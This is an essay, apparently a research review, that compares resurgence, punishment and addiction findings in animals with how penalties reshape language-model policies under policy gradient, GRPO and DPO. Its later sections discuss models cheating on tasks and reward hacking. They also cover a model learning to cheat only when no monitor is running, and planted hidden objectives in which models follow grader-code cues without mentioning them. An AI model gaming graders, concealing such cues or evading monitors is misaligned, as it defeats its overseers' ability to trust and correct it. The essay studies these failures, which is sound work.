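*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* looked at 25 treatments of this sort, at the stage where therapists began to reward the new request less often. Destructive behaviour came back at least once in 19 of them (76%), and at 47 of the 111 individual steps from a richer reward schedule to a leaner one. It came back even though the therapists had not started rewarding it again and had only made the new request less rewarding.

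The standard laboratory procedure for studying resurgence has three phases. In *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025), rats first spent 25 sessions pressing a target lever for food pellets, which became available about every ten seconds. By the end they were pressing about 47 times a minute. In the second phase, the target lever stopped producing food and a new lever produced it at the same rate. The rats switched to the new lever, and after 13 sessions they rarely pressed the old one. In the third phase, neither lever produced food, and rats that had always been able to get food from the new lever during the second phase went back to pressing the old one.

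An older explanation of this treats behaviour like a moving object. In behavioural momentum theory, the rate of reward corresponds to the object's mass and the rate of responding to its velocity, so a richly rewarded behaviour is hard to stop. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a version for therapists:

B(t) / B(0) = 10^(−t(c + dr + pR) / √(r + R))

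The left side is the rate of the target behaviour after t sessions of treatment, as a share of its original rate. The terms in the numerator are forces that slow the behaviour down. The constant c represents the broken link between response and reward, dr the change the animal notices when its old reward, which arrived at rate r, disappears, and pR the disruption caused by the alternative reward, which arrives at rate R. The denominator is the mass, and includes every reward the animal has had in that setting.

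Suppose both rewards come 120 times an hour, with c = 1, d = 0.001 and p = 0.02. After five sessions of treatment, the target behaviour is down to 7% of its original rate. If the alternative reward then stops, pR becomes zero, and the behaviour rises to 37% of its original rate in the next session. On this account, the alternative reward had been suppressing the behaviour.

Because t multiplies everything, a long treatment should leave little behaviour to come back. With the same numbers, a test in session 20 would give a rate of 4%. But Shahan and colleagues note that the effect of longer treatments on resurgence is detectable in tightly controlled animal experiments but too small to matter in a clinic, and two clinical studies confirmed this.

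### Resurgence as choice

Timothy Shahan and Andrew Craig proposed a different theory in "Resurgence as Choice" (2017). It starts from the matching law, the finding that animals divide their responses between options roughly in proportion to what each option pays. Resurgence on this view needs no special mechanism, because an animal that presses the target lever is just choosing between the levers in the usual way. The rate of the target response is

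B_T = k × V_T / (V_T + V_Alt + 1/A)

where V_T and V_Alt are the values of the target and the alternative, and k is the highest possible response rate. A is how much the available rewards excite the animal. It equals a × (V_T + V_Alt), so when both options are nearly worthless, 1/A is large and the animal does little of either.

Let k be 100 presses a minute and a be 1. At the end of treatment, the target lever has a remaining value of 1 and the alternative has a value of 19. The target rate is 100 × 1 / (1 + 19 + 0.05), or about 5 presses a minute. When the alternative stops producing rewards, its value drops to 4. The target lever's value is still 1, but its rate almost quadruples to 100 × 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.2), or about 19 presses a minute. Even if the target lever's value fell to 0.8, the rat would press it about 16 times a minute.

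The theory requires the target to keep some value through a long extinction, but under the Rescorla-Wagner rule its value would soon fall almost to zero. Shahan and Craig therefore assume that the animal keeps a record of past sessions and takes a weighted average of them, in which a session t days ago has a weight proportional to 1/t^c. The exponent c is at least 1 and grows with the rate of reward. These weights shrink more and more slowly as sessions age, so old rewards continue to have some effect on the target's value.

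The same averaging produces spontaneous recovery. Suppose an animal has ten daily sessions with a reward rate of 1, followed by ten with none, and c is 1. The next day, the rewarded sessions have 19% of the total weight, so the value is 0.19. If the animal instead spends 30 days at home without any further sessions, the value rises to 0.44, because all the sessions are now fairly old and the recent ones outweigh the earlier ones by less.

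This theory is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace a bad behaviour with a good one, because the good behaviour can't always be rewarded. A coding agent that has learned to solve problems honestly is in a comparable position when a problem has no honest solution, although a language model may not weigh its options in this way. But the experiment also showed how to prevent resurgence. Shahan and colleagues divided their 49 rats into five groups that differed only in the second phase. In four of the groups, every other session was an "off" session in which pressing the new lever earned no reward either.

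| Length of "off" sessions | Pressing on the target lever when the new lever stopped paying for good |
|---|---|
| No "off" sessions | Rose the most |
| 5 minutes | Rose, and not reliably less than without "off" sessions |
| 15 minutes | Rose, but significantly less |
| 5 minutes at first, increasing to 30 | No significant rise |
| 30 minutes | No significant rise |

The "off" sessions seem to have taught the rats that when the new lever stops producing rewards, the old one isn't producing them either. The rats pressed the old lever more during short "off" sessions, but over the whole treatment no group pressed it more than the others. With only nine or ten rats in each group, finding no significant rise doesn't rule out a small one. Still, the difference between no "off" sessions and long ones was large.

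To fit these results, the researchers used a later version of the choice theory with extra terms for what the rats learn from the presence or absence of pellets on the new lever. The fitted maximum of these terms was 2.7 for rats without "off" sessions and 10.3 for those with the longest ones. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in the groups' response rates, with five adjustable numbers for 205 data points. Because the researchers estimated the two maximums from the same data, the fit is more a good description of the results than an independent prediction.

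According to the model, the treatment changed what the rats inferred from losing the other reward, but did not erase the target lever's value. That may be enough to prevent relapse in practice, as long as losing the other reward is the only trigger.

### Extinction in a transformer's working memory

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) looked for some of these effects in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. A variant called linear attention stores information from the earlier text in a fixed-size table of numbers and updates the table with each new item. Qiao noticed that the update rules engineers had invented for this table match rules from the study of animal learning term for term.

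The simplest is the Hebbian rule, which adds every new pairing of cue and outcome to the table. A cue without an outcome adds zero, so unrewarded trials never weaken what is already there. A network called DeltaNet instead adds the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome the table predicted, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A third rule lets everything in the table fade over time. A fourth, which Qiao adapted from a 1980 theory by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, corrects errors faster for cues with a history of surprises.

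Qiao paired cues with outcomes, then presented the cues alone and measured how much the response declined. One set of tests applied the equations directly to artificial stimuli. The other used small models that had learned to recall pairings in general but had never been exposed to an extinction procedure.

| Update rule | Response lost, equations alone | Response lost, trained one-layer models |
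|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 0% | 0% |
| Hebbian with fading | 18% | 1% |
| Rescorla-Wagner (DeltaNet) | 97% | 96% |
| Pearce-Hall | 100% | 76% |
| Softmax attention | 50% | 99% |

The last row is softmax attention, the standard kind, which keeps all the earlier items and averages over them. The 50% only reflects the design of the test, in which half the trials had an outcome. Softmax attention matches none of the animal rules exactly, so the theory can't explain why the trained softmax models lost almost the whole response.

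Qiao then presented other cues and outcomes before testing the extinguished cue again, and found no spontaneous recovery across 60 trained models in 20 settings. The largest average rise in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. The largest rise in any single model was 1.62%, but that model's response to a cue it had never seen also rose by 1.19%. An earlier version of the test seemed to show about 8% recovery in two-layer DeltaNet models. This apparent recovery disappeared when Qiao accounted for the response to unseen cues and stopped testing at text positions beyond those used in training.

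Relearning under the Rescorla-Wagner rule was no quicker either. One new pairing after extinction produced 1.06 times the response that it produced for a fresh cue. Under the Hebbian rule the ratio was 11, because the old association had never gone. So a system that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule in a single table does unlearn. Qiao also proved that recovery is impossible in such a table as long as the later cues share no features with the extinguished one. Animals differ because they seem to keep either a second memory or a record of the past, which a single table cannot store.

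These results are about what a model learns from its input text. The table starts empty with each new text, and the weights do not change. The results therefore can't show whether penalties during training erase a disposition from the weights. Researchers test that by training a model further, as He and colleagues did. The models also had only one or two layers, and Qiao tested the effect of a delay but not of a return to an earlier context.

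An artificial agent that did learn through its weights behaved more like a rat. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (2021) describes a reinforcement learning agent that used camera images to navigate a T-shaped maze and learned to take the turn that led to the larger reward. The researchers then changed the surroundings and removed the extra reward for that turn. The agent kept taking it for about 50 trials before the habit gradually faded. When the original surroundings returned, it abruptly started taking the turn again. A network that receives different images in the two settings can learn to stop in one without unlearning the habit in the other, so it can show renewal without a theory of hidden situations.

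## When punishment stops a behaviour and when it does not

Extinction only withholds a reward, while punishment makes something unpleasant follow the response. Early experiments suggested that punishment is no surer a way to get rid of a behaviour. In 1938 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described rats that had learned to press a lever for food and then stopped getting any. For half of them, the lever also slapped their paws at each press during the first ten minutes of extinction. These rats pressed much less at first but caught up after the slaps ended, and by the end of the second day both groups had pressed about the same number of times.

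William Estes got a similar result in 1944 with electric shocks. A short period of punishment delayed the rats' lever presses but did not reduce their total number. Shocks given regardless of what a rat was doing suppressed pressing about as much as shocks given for pressing. Estes therefore thought the rats had become afraid of the situation rather than learned not to press the lever.

In a 1966 review based largely on pigeons that pecked a disc for food, Nathan Azrin and William Holz found that the effect of punishment depended on its intensity. Pecking dropped under weak shocks and then recovered, but intense shocks could stop it completely for long periods, even though pecks would still have brought food. Punishment worked best when it was intense from the start, came immediately and followed every peck, and when the bird had another way to get food. Pigeons that got gradually stronger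 shocks kept pecking at intensities that would have stopped them if introduced suddenly.

These conditions explain most of the disagreement. Skinner's slaps were mild and stopped after ten minutes, which left the rats plenty of time to find out that they had ended. Azrin and Holz mostly described behaviour while punishment continued. Developers who penalize a model only in training are closer to Skinner's case, but they have an advantage because a released model with fixed weights can't gradually learn from experience that the penalties have ended.

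A shock also suppresses behaviour less if it comes just before a reward. In a typical experiment, the rat is shocked as soon as it responds but still has to walk to the food tray. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, a 2018 review, explains that the shock then becomes a signal for food, which makes it less aversive. In 1961, Holz and Azrin punished pigeons only during periods when pecking produced food, and the birds came to peck more when they were shocked than when they were not.

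### Punishment in one place

In 2015 Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers tested whether punishment carries over from one place to another. Their rats first pressed a lever for food in one chamber. In a second chamber, pressing brought shocks as well as food, and the rats stopped. When the researchers then tested them without food or shocks, the rats hardly pressed in the second chamber but pressed strongly in the first. In another experiment, pressing also returned in a third chamber that the rats had never seen.

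Other rats got the same shocks in the second chamber at times unrelated to their own presses, and they kept pressing. This conflicts with what Estes found and means fear of the chamber can't explain the suppression here.

A further experiment gave the two chambers the same history of food and shocks. Rats learned to press a lever in one chamber and pull a chain in the other, and the researchers then punished each action in the opposite chamber. Each action came back in the chamber where it had never brought a shock. The rats had learned not to perform a particular action in a particular chamber, much as Bouton's account of extinction would predict.

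*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* lists several other studies that found renewal after punishment. It points out that an animal in extinction learns that its response no longer produces the reward, while a punished animal usually keeps getting the reward along with the shock. A punished rat therefore has no reason to think that the lever has stopped producing food. If it associates the shocks with another room, pressing is as worthwhile as it was before the punishment.

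### Cocaine despite shocks

Two studies from 2004 made resistance to punishment a standard sign of addiction in animals. In one, Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats give themselves cocaine for about three months. They then measured whether each rat kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it kept taking cocaine when shocks came with it. A rat met a test's criterion if it scored in roughly the top third, and 17% met all three.

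That 17% is a sign that the three tendencies go together, because only about 4% of the rats would have met all three criteria if the tendencies were unrelated. It is not the share of rats that ignored the shocks, which the top-third rule fixed in advance.

Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt tested the threat of punishment rather than punishment itself, by playing a tone that rats had learned to associate with shock. The tone suppressed cocaine seeking in rats that had taken the drug for a short time, but not in those that had taken it for a long time. Rats with a long history of working for sugar still stopped when they heard the tone, so long practice alone doesn't explain the difference. The study compared groups and doesn't report what share of individual rats persisted.

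The share of animals that keep taking a drug despite shocks also varies with the drug, the shock and how persistence is defined. In *Role of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus in heroin self-administration*, 6 of 13 rats (46%) took about as much heroin with shocks as without, while the other seven cut their intake by 83%. The two groups had not differed in their heroin use before the shocks.

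*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes experiments from Serge Ahmed's laboratory in which rats would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin. When the same rats could choose between the two, most reliably chose saccharin. A minority of rats choose cocaine, and according to Redish these are also the rats that will accept a shock to get it.

### Is the reward worth it, or is the cause unknown?

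A rat may keep pressing a lever that shocks it because it wants the reward enough to accept the shock. Incentive-sensitization theory would explain persistent drug use this way. But the rat may also keep pressing because it has not learned that pressing causes the shocks.

In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested both possibilities. They trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. Then, in six daily sessions, pressing one lever also turned on a ten-second warning signal about once a minute, and each signal ended in a foot shock. Pressing the other lever turned on a harmless signal. Fifteen rats learned to avoid the dangerous lever and 33 did not.

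Those 33 rats pressed no more eagerly than the others before the shocks began, which suggests that the food did not outweigh the shock for them. The warning signal interrupted their pressing just as much, so the shock probably bothered them no less. They also slowed down a little on both levers, as animals do when shocks come whatever they do. A rat that had accepted the shock to get the food would have had no reason to slow down on the safe lever.

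Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues conclude that the 33 rats feared the shocks but had not worked out what caused them. They concede that the rats might instead have known the cause but been unable to stop pressing that one lever. Most presses had no bad consequence, which must have made the connection harder to spot.

The team turned the task into a computer game for human players because they can report what they believe. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 135 students clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. A click on one planet also had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship that took 20% of the player's points. The other planet attracted harmless ships just as often.

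After three rounds with pirates, 43 players were avoiding the dangerous planet and 92 were not. Both groups disliked the attacks equally and knew which type of ship attacked, but the 92 hadn't learned which planet the pirates came from. They also liked the rewards slightly less than the 43 did, which is the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. The groups did not differ on questionnaires about impulsivity, anxiety and personality.

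The most direct way to separate the explanations is to tell people what causes the attacks. If they already think the points are worth the attacks, the information should change nothing. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) told 167 new players the cause after three rounds with pirates, and checked that everyone had understood. Before being told, 34 players were already avoiding the dangerous planet. Of the other 133, 92 (about 69%) began avoiding it as soon as they knew, so their problem had been ignorance, while 41 carried on as before.

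Another experiment in the same paper varied how often the punishment came while keeping the average loss the same. For some players, a click on the dangerous planet had a 10% chance of an attack that took 40% of their points, and for others a 40% chance of an attack that took 10%. Either way, the expected loss is 4% of the player's points per click. A click earns 50 points on average, so clicking on the dangerous planet loses more points than it earns on average once a player has over 1,250 points (ignoring a shield that sometimes blocked attacks).

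Players avoided the planet more when attacks were frequent and mild than when they were rare and severe. Those who had faced the rare, severe attacks were also more likely to keep choosing the planet after learning what caused them. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, found the same advantage for frequent punishment among 267 people in 24 countries. Of these, 70 learned from the attacks, 126 switched only when told the cause, and 71 persisted even then. When 128 of the participants played again six months later, most showed the same pattern.

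Neither explanation fits the people who persisted. They disliked the attacks as much as anyone and had passed a test on what caused them. Some changed their beliefs about the planets without changing what they clicked. Zeng and colleagues also argue against habit, because these players described their clicks accurately and called their strategy the best. The players may have distrusted the information. In the 2023 experiments, those who later persisted had tended to gain points while under attack, which would have given them less reason to change. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Losing points in a game is also trivial compared with what addiction can do to someone's life.

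For cocaine, strong motivation seems the better explanation. The drug experiments usually tied the shock more closely to the response, so the cause was easier to detect. In the study by Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues, the rats that resisted shocks also tended to work harder for a dose, but the rats that pressed for food showed no such link. Drugs may still make it harder to learn what causes a punishment, as Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026) add another possibility in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*. Frustration normally makes people try harder for a while and then give up, but it may no longer make some drug users give up. No study has tested this directly.

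A penalty changes a language model's weights whether or not the model can identify which of its actions led to it. The rats' failure to find the cause is therefore a poor guide to how penalties fail in training. The update may still be crude, because a long episode contains many harmless actions that get the same penalty.

### A drug signal that learning cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, offered a mathematical explanation of why drug users become less responsive to costs. It starts from the idea that bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error δ, which shrinks to zero once an ordinary reward becomes predictable. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the user predicts its effects. Redish therefore gave the error for a drug an extra term, D:

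δ = max{γ^d × [R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

R is the reward, s and s′ are the situations before and after taking the drug, and d is the delay between them. V and γ mean the same as in the critic's formula. The "max" takes the larger of the two quantities, so the error can never fall below D. For an ordinary reward, the error is calculated without D and can be zero or negative.

If the drug comes without delay and nothing of value follows it, the error is the larger of R − V + D and D. In one of his simulations, Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. If V starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of an ordinary reward of 1 climbs towards 1 without passing it, but the drug's value passes 1 at the 36th dose. After that the error stays at 0.025, so each dose adds 0.0025 to the value, which reaches 2 after 400 more doses.

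A fixed cost of 1.5 would deter this user at first but not after those 436 doses. In the simulations, rising costs reduced drug taking about half as steeply as they reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. If a shock came at the same moment as the drug and counted as a negative reward, it would not affect learning. A shock worth −3 would make R equal to −2, but the error would still be 0.025 and the drug's value would keep rising. This calculation treats punishment as negative reward. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, which presents a later model of addiction, calls that a somewhat controversial assumption about the brain.

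Redish considered it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, because the brain adapts to a drug. In a version of the model where dopamine lost 1% of its effect with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated users behaved much the same.

*Blocking* is a standard effect in animal learning. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and a light is then added, the animal learns little about the light, because the food causes no prediction error. The model predicts that cocaine should always cause an error, so the animal should learn about the light as well.

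Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested whether a tone already paired with cocaine would block learning about a light added later. They used two groups of rats that gave themselves cocaine. For five sessions, one group heard a tone with every injection and the other got no signal. For the next five sessions, both groups got the tone and a light together. The researchers then let the rats press a lever that turned on the light. Rats that had no signal in the first five sessions worked for the light, but rats that had heard the tone from the start did not. The tone had blocked learning about the light, just as it would have with food.

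In a second test, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other (*Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*). Redish's model predicts that every extra dose should have made the remaining lever more valuable, but the results again did not fit this prediction.

In his 2021 chapter, Redish replies that most rats that take drugs never become addicted, so an average over all rats may hide the effect. He cites a 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, in which most rats showed blocking with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, although they showed normal blocking with food. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the theory of how drugs act to some animals. Redish says no one yet knows whether the rats that prefer cocaine to saccharin and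 accept shocks to get it also fail to show blocking.

Gambling is also a problem for the model. *Disordered gambling* notes that the model implies only drugs can create addiction, because only drugs raise dopamine directly. If gambling can be addictive too, there must be at least one other route to addiction.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no D. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* simulated such an agent, and the error at the goal was large in the first episode but had faded away by the 30th. If trainers then replaced a reward of 1 with a penalty of −2, the first error would be −3, and the value would keep falling until it reached −2.

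This kind of resistance therefore doesn't carry over to trained agents by default. Even a grader that always gave slightly too much reward wouldn't produce it, because the agent would come to expect the extra reward and the prediction error would still shrink to zero. Only a fault in the update itself could produce it, by adding something to the error that no prediction could cancel.

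## What a penalty does to a policy, step by step

A penalty can change a policy only through the training update, and the size of that update depends on how often the agent already misbehaves. An agent with just two possible actions, cheating and solving the problem, is enough to show this. Its policy has one adjustable number, the preference θ, which sets the probability of cheating:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

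When θ is 0, the agent cheats half the time. Suppose cheating earns −1 and solving earns +1. In the basic policy gradient method, the push on θ after each answer is the reward times the rate at which a rise in θ changes the log-probability of the action just taken. A rise in θ increases the log-probability of cheating at a rate of 1 − p and lowers that of solving at a rate of p. The agent cheats with probability p and solves with probability 1 − p, so the average push on θ is

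p × (1 − p) × r_cheat − (1 − p) × p × r_solve = p(1 − p)(r_cheat − r_solve)

The difference in reward is −2 here, which gives these values:

| Probability of cheating | Average push on θ |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 |

Learning is slow both when the agent nearly always cheats and when it almost never does. In the first case, it gets a penalty nearly every time, but each penalty barely moves θ because 1 − p is only 0.001. An honest answer would move θ about a thousand times as far, but the agent gives one only once in a thousand tries. In the second case, each penalty moves θ much further, but the agent rarely cheats, so it is rarely penalized.

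If each update moves θ by a tenth of the average push, the agent needs about 5,060 updates to go from cheating 99.9% of the time to 50%, but only about 540 more to reach 1%. Reaching 0.1% takes another 4,500, and reaching 0.01% takes 45,000 more. Raising the penalty from −1 to −10 makes the push only 5.5 times as strong, while the pushes in the first two rows of the table differ by a factor of 250.

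The same pattern appears in real training runs, though the exact counts differ because a language model chooses among thousands of text fragments at each step and its weights affect all of them at once. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same p(1 − p) factor for a single fragment. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the average update for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's answers to it all earn nearly the same reward. This also holds for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that uses a critic. Optimizers that rescale each update don't solve the problem, because prompts with more varied rewards still contribute most of each update.

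### Groups in which every answer is a cheat

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all cheats, because none of them scores above or below the group's average. If the model cheats with probability 0.999 and answers a prompt eight times, the chance that all eight answers are cheats is 0.999^8, or about 99.2%.

Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because the average falls by the same amount as each reward. *BV-Blend* (2026) gives a short proof that this is true of any constant. Subtracting the same penalty from every answer, including honest ones, never changes what GRPO learns. It also doesn't change the average push in the two-action example, where only the difference between the rewards matters.

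Nearly all of the remaining 0.8% of groups contain one honest answer and seven cheats. The honest answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each cheat gets −0.38, so these rare groups have a strong effect. Averaged over all groups, the push on θ is about −0.0026, slightly stronger than in the basic method. GRPO would therefore eventually eliminate the cheating, but a training run of 2,000 prompts would include only about 16 of these mixed groups.

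Uniform groups become common again once the training starts to succeed. When the model cheats 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain only honest answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how the middle band of prompts on which the model's answers still disagree shrinks from both ends during training. Trainers may not notice, because according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the loss and accuracy curves can look stable after the updates have stopped having any effect.

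*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, such as replacing uniform groups with newly sampled ones. At a cheating rate of 99.9%, this would take about 125 groups, or 1,000 answers, for each useful group. It would not work for a model that never gives an honest answer.

SFT avoids the problem because the trainer supplies the honest answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that SFT pushes a fragment up in proportion to 1 minus the fragment's current probability. For an honest answer with a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999, about 500 times what the policy gradient gives in the example. This is why a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning can help so much.

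Too much SFT can bring the problem back. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a small coding model went through increasing amounts of SFT before GRPO. More SFT improved its first attempts but lowered the best score it reached during GRPO from 0.806 to 0.481, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked. The paper attributes the drop to the model's answers becoming too similar to differ in reward.

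### What a penalty never reaches

Zhu and colleagues point out that penalties stop changing a model once it has stopped making the mistake. They consider this an advantage because the model doesn't keep narrowing its range of answers to problems it has already mastered. But if the goal is to remove a disposition, training ends with a little of the behaviour left and almost no pressure to remove it.

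The update from a penalty includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, so penalties barely change tokens the model is very sure of. This can be useful, because a wrong answer to a maths problem is mostly ordinary grammar, which the model should keep. But the factor is just as small when the model is very sure of a cheat, so penalties barely change the cheat either.

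Trainers also cannot penalize behavior they don't observe. Suppose an unusual kind of problem makes a model cheat about once in a million answers. A training run with 100,000 answers then has a 90% chance of including no cases. Imperfect detection weakens the penalty too. If a monitor catches half of all cheats and the other half earn +1, the average reward for cheating is 0, and the difference from honest work shrinks from −2 to −1. If the monitor always misses a type of cheat, the difference is zero. An agent that can tell when a monitor is running may learn to cheat only when none is.

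### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability a penalty removes from one action goes to others. If the only two actions are cheating and answering honestly, penalizing cheating makes the honest answer more likely, but with more options, the probability might shift to another form of cheating.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a common version of a cheat 90% of the time, an honest solution 9% of the time and a rare version of the cheat 1% of the time. Its trainers have a recorded example of the rare version and train directly against it. With a learning rate of 1, a single update cuts the rare version from 1% to about 0.2%. But it also raises the common version from 90% to 95.6% and cuts honest solutions from 9% to 4.3%.

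This happens because lowering one answer's score raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer gains the most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It is worst when the penalized answer was already unlikely. If the trainers had penalized the common version with the same learning rate, its share would have dropped to 88.2% and honest solutions would have risen to 10.7%. Penalizing answers the model has just produced is therefore safer than penalizing examples from elsewhere, because a model seldom produces an answer to which it gives a low probability.

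Ren and Sutherland tested their analysis on small models from the Pythia and Qwen families. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers collected in advance and tracked the probabilities of many related answers, such as rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these answers became less likely, and the probability shifted to whatever text was already most likely under the model at each step. The log-likelihood of that text rose from −113 to −63.

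Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are more likely when DPO begins. After DPO, models trained this way beat models trained the usual way in 65% to 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 52% to 60% of those judged by Claude. But if the rejected answers are examples of cheating, this remedy requires first training the model to cheat.

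DPO can even make the preferred answer less likely. It trains the model to widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which can happen when both fall but the rejected answer's falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They showed it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Displacement can be harmless, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes".

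Razin and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. They trace the effect to pairs of answers that the network represents similarly, where lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the training objective.

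GRPO has a milder version of the problem, although it trains on the model's own answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that single updates on maths problems sometimes failed to make correct answers more likely, or made them less likely. The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right, such as a correct result in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every part of a wrong answer equally, including the steps it shares with correct ones. A cheating program probably also shares a lot of code with an honest one.

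This can ruin a training run for agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. From about step 60, correct answers became steadily less likely even though the reward was still rising, and after step 120 training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a good search, which got the same penalty as the mistakes that followed. The collapse stopped when the researchers added a term that resists these drops in likelihood.

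### Penalties that teach something useful

Penalties can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems using only its wrong answers, each scored −1. They had to switch off reward normalization, which would have cancelled out a batch of identical scores. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved on its first attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

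| Training | First attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Only rewards for right answers | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Only penalties for wrong answers | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy, and unlike the other methods, it didn't make the model lose any solutions it could previously find. It worked because the untrained model already solved most of the problems, so much of the probability removed from wrong answers went to right ones. A model that nearly always cheats rarely gives good answers, so less of the removed probability would go to them. Zhu and colleagues note that performance declined after hundreds of penalty-only updates, and that they tested only Qwen models.

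Removing penalties can also do harm. When Deng, Ren and colleagues dropped them from GRPO, average performance fell by 1.3%. They got better results by keeping the penalties but weakening them on the parts of wrong answers that also appear in right ones.

The choice of bad examples matters, but the evidence is mixed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors, yet near misses also cause displacement. Both can be true because an almost correct answer shows precisely where the mistake lies, but a method that penalizes the whole answer wastes that information and damages the good part.

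These effects can also change over the course of training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each update had moved a model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. In PPO and GRPO, rewards pulled the model towards its final answers throughout, while penalties pushed it away from them. Wang and colleagues think the penalties may keep the model exploring alternatives. In DPO, on prompts unlike those in training, penalties at first pushed the model away from its final answers and later towards them. Squeezing describes the effect of single updates, so we can't use it alone to predict where a long run will end.

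A penalty may also teach a model about what it penalizes. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, imagines developers penalizing an AI for exploiting a bug in their code, and the AI memorizing the bug in order to avoid it. To test whether such knowledge could resurface, he used DPO to make a small model, Pythia-160M, assign very low probability to 2,560 random passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse".

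The model had only seen the other 5% as examples of what to avoid. After "reverse", it gave them 13% more probability than chance. This is a small effect in an artificial setup. Roger had to freeze half the network to get it, and he measured it at its peak during training. But it shows that making a text unlikely in one context can leave information about that text in the weights, where another context can bring it out.

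### Five methods against the same planted habits

In 2026 researchers compared five training methods on model organisms with planted habits, which they called hidden objectives. They added one of three cues to multiple-choice exam questions: grading code that revealed the answer the grader would accept, metadata containing an answer, or the opinion of a made-up authority. They trained Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to follow the cue instead of working out the answer. The two smaller models then followed the cue 100% of the time and almost never mentioned it.

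Next, the researchers tried to train the habits away with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from a teacher's signal. The table shows the drop in the cue-following rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Average fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 | 63 to 95 |
| SDFT | 16 | 0 to 70 |
| GRPO and PPO | 13 | 0 to 98 |
| DPO | 9 | 0 to 69 |

The averages for reinforcement learning combine runs that worked with runs that did nothing. GRPO cut Llama's use of the grading code by 82 points with one random seed, by 77 with another and by 0 with a third. In every failed run, all the advantages in the training logs were zero, as the arithmetic for uniform groups predicts. The researchers also sampled eight answers from Qwen to each of 30 prompts, at temperatures up to 2.0, and every answer followed the cue.

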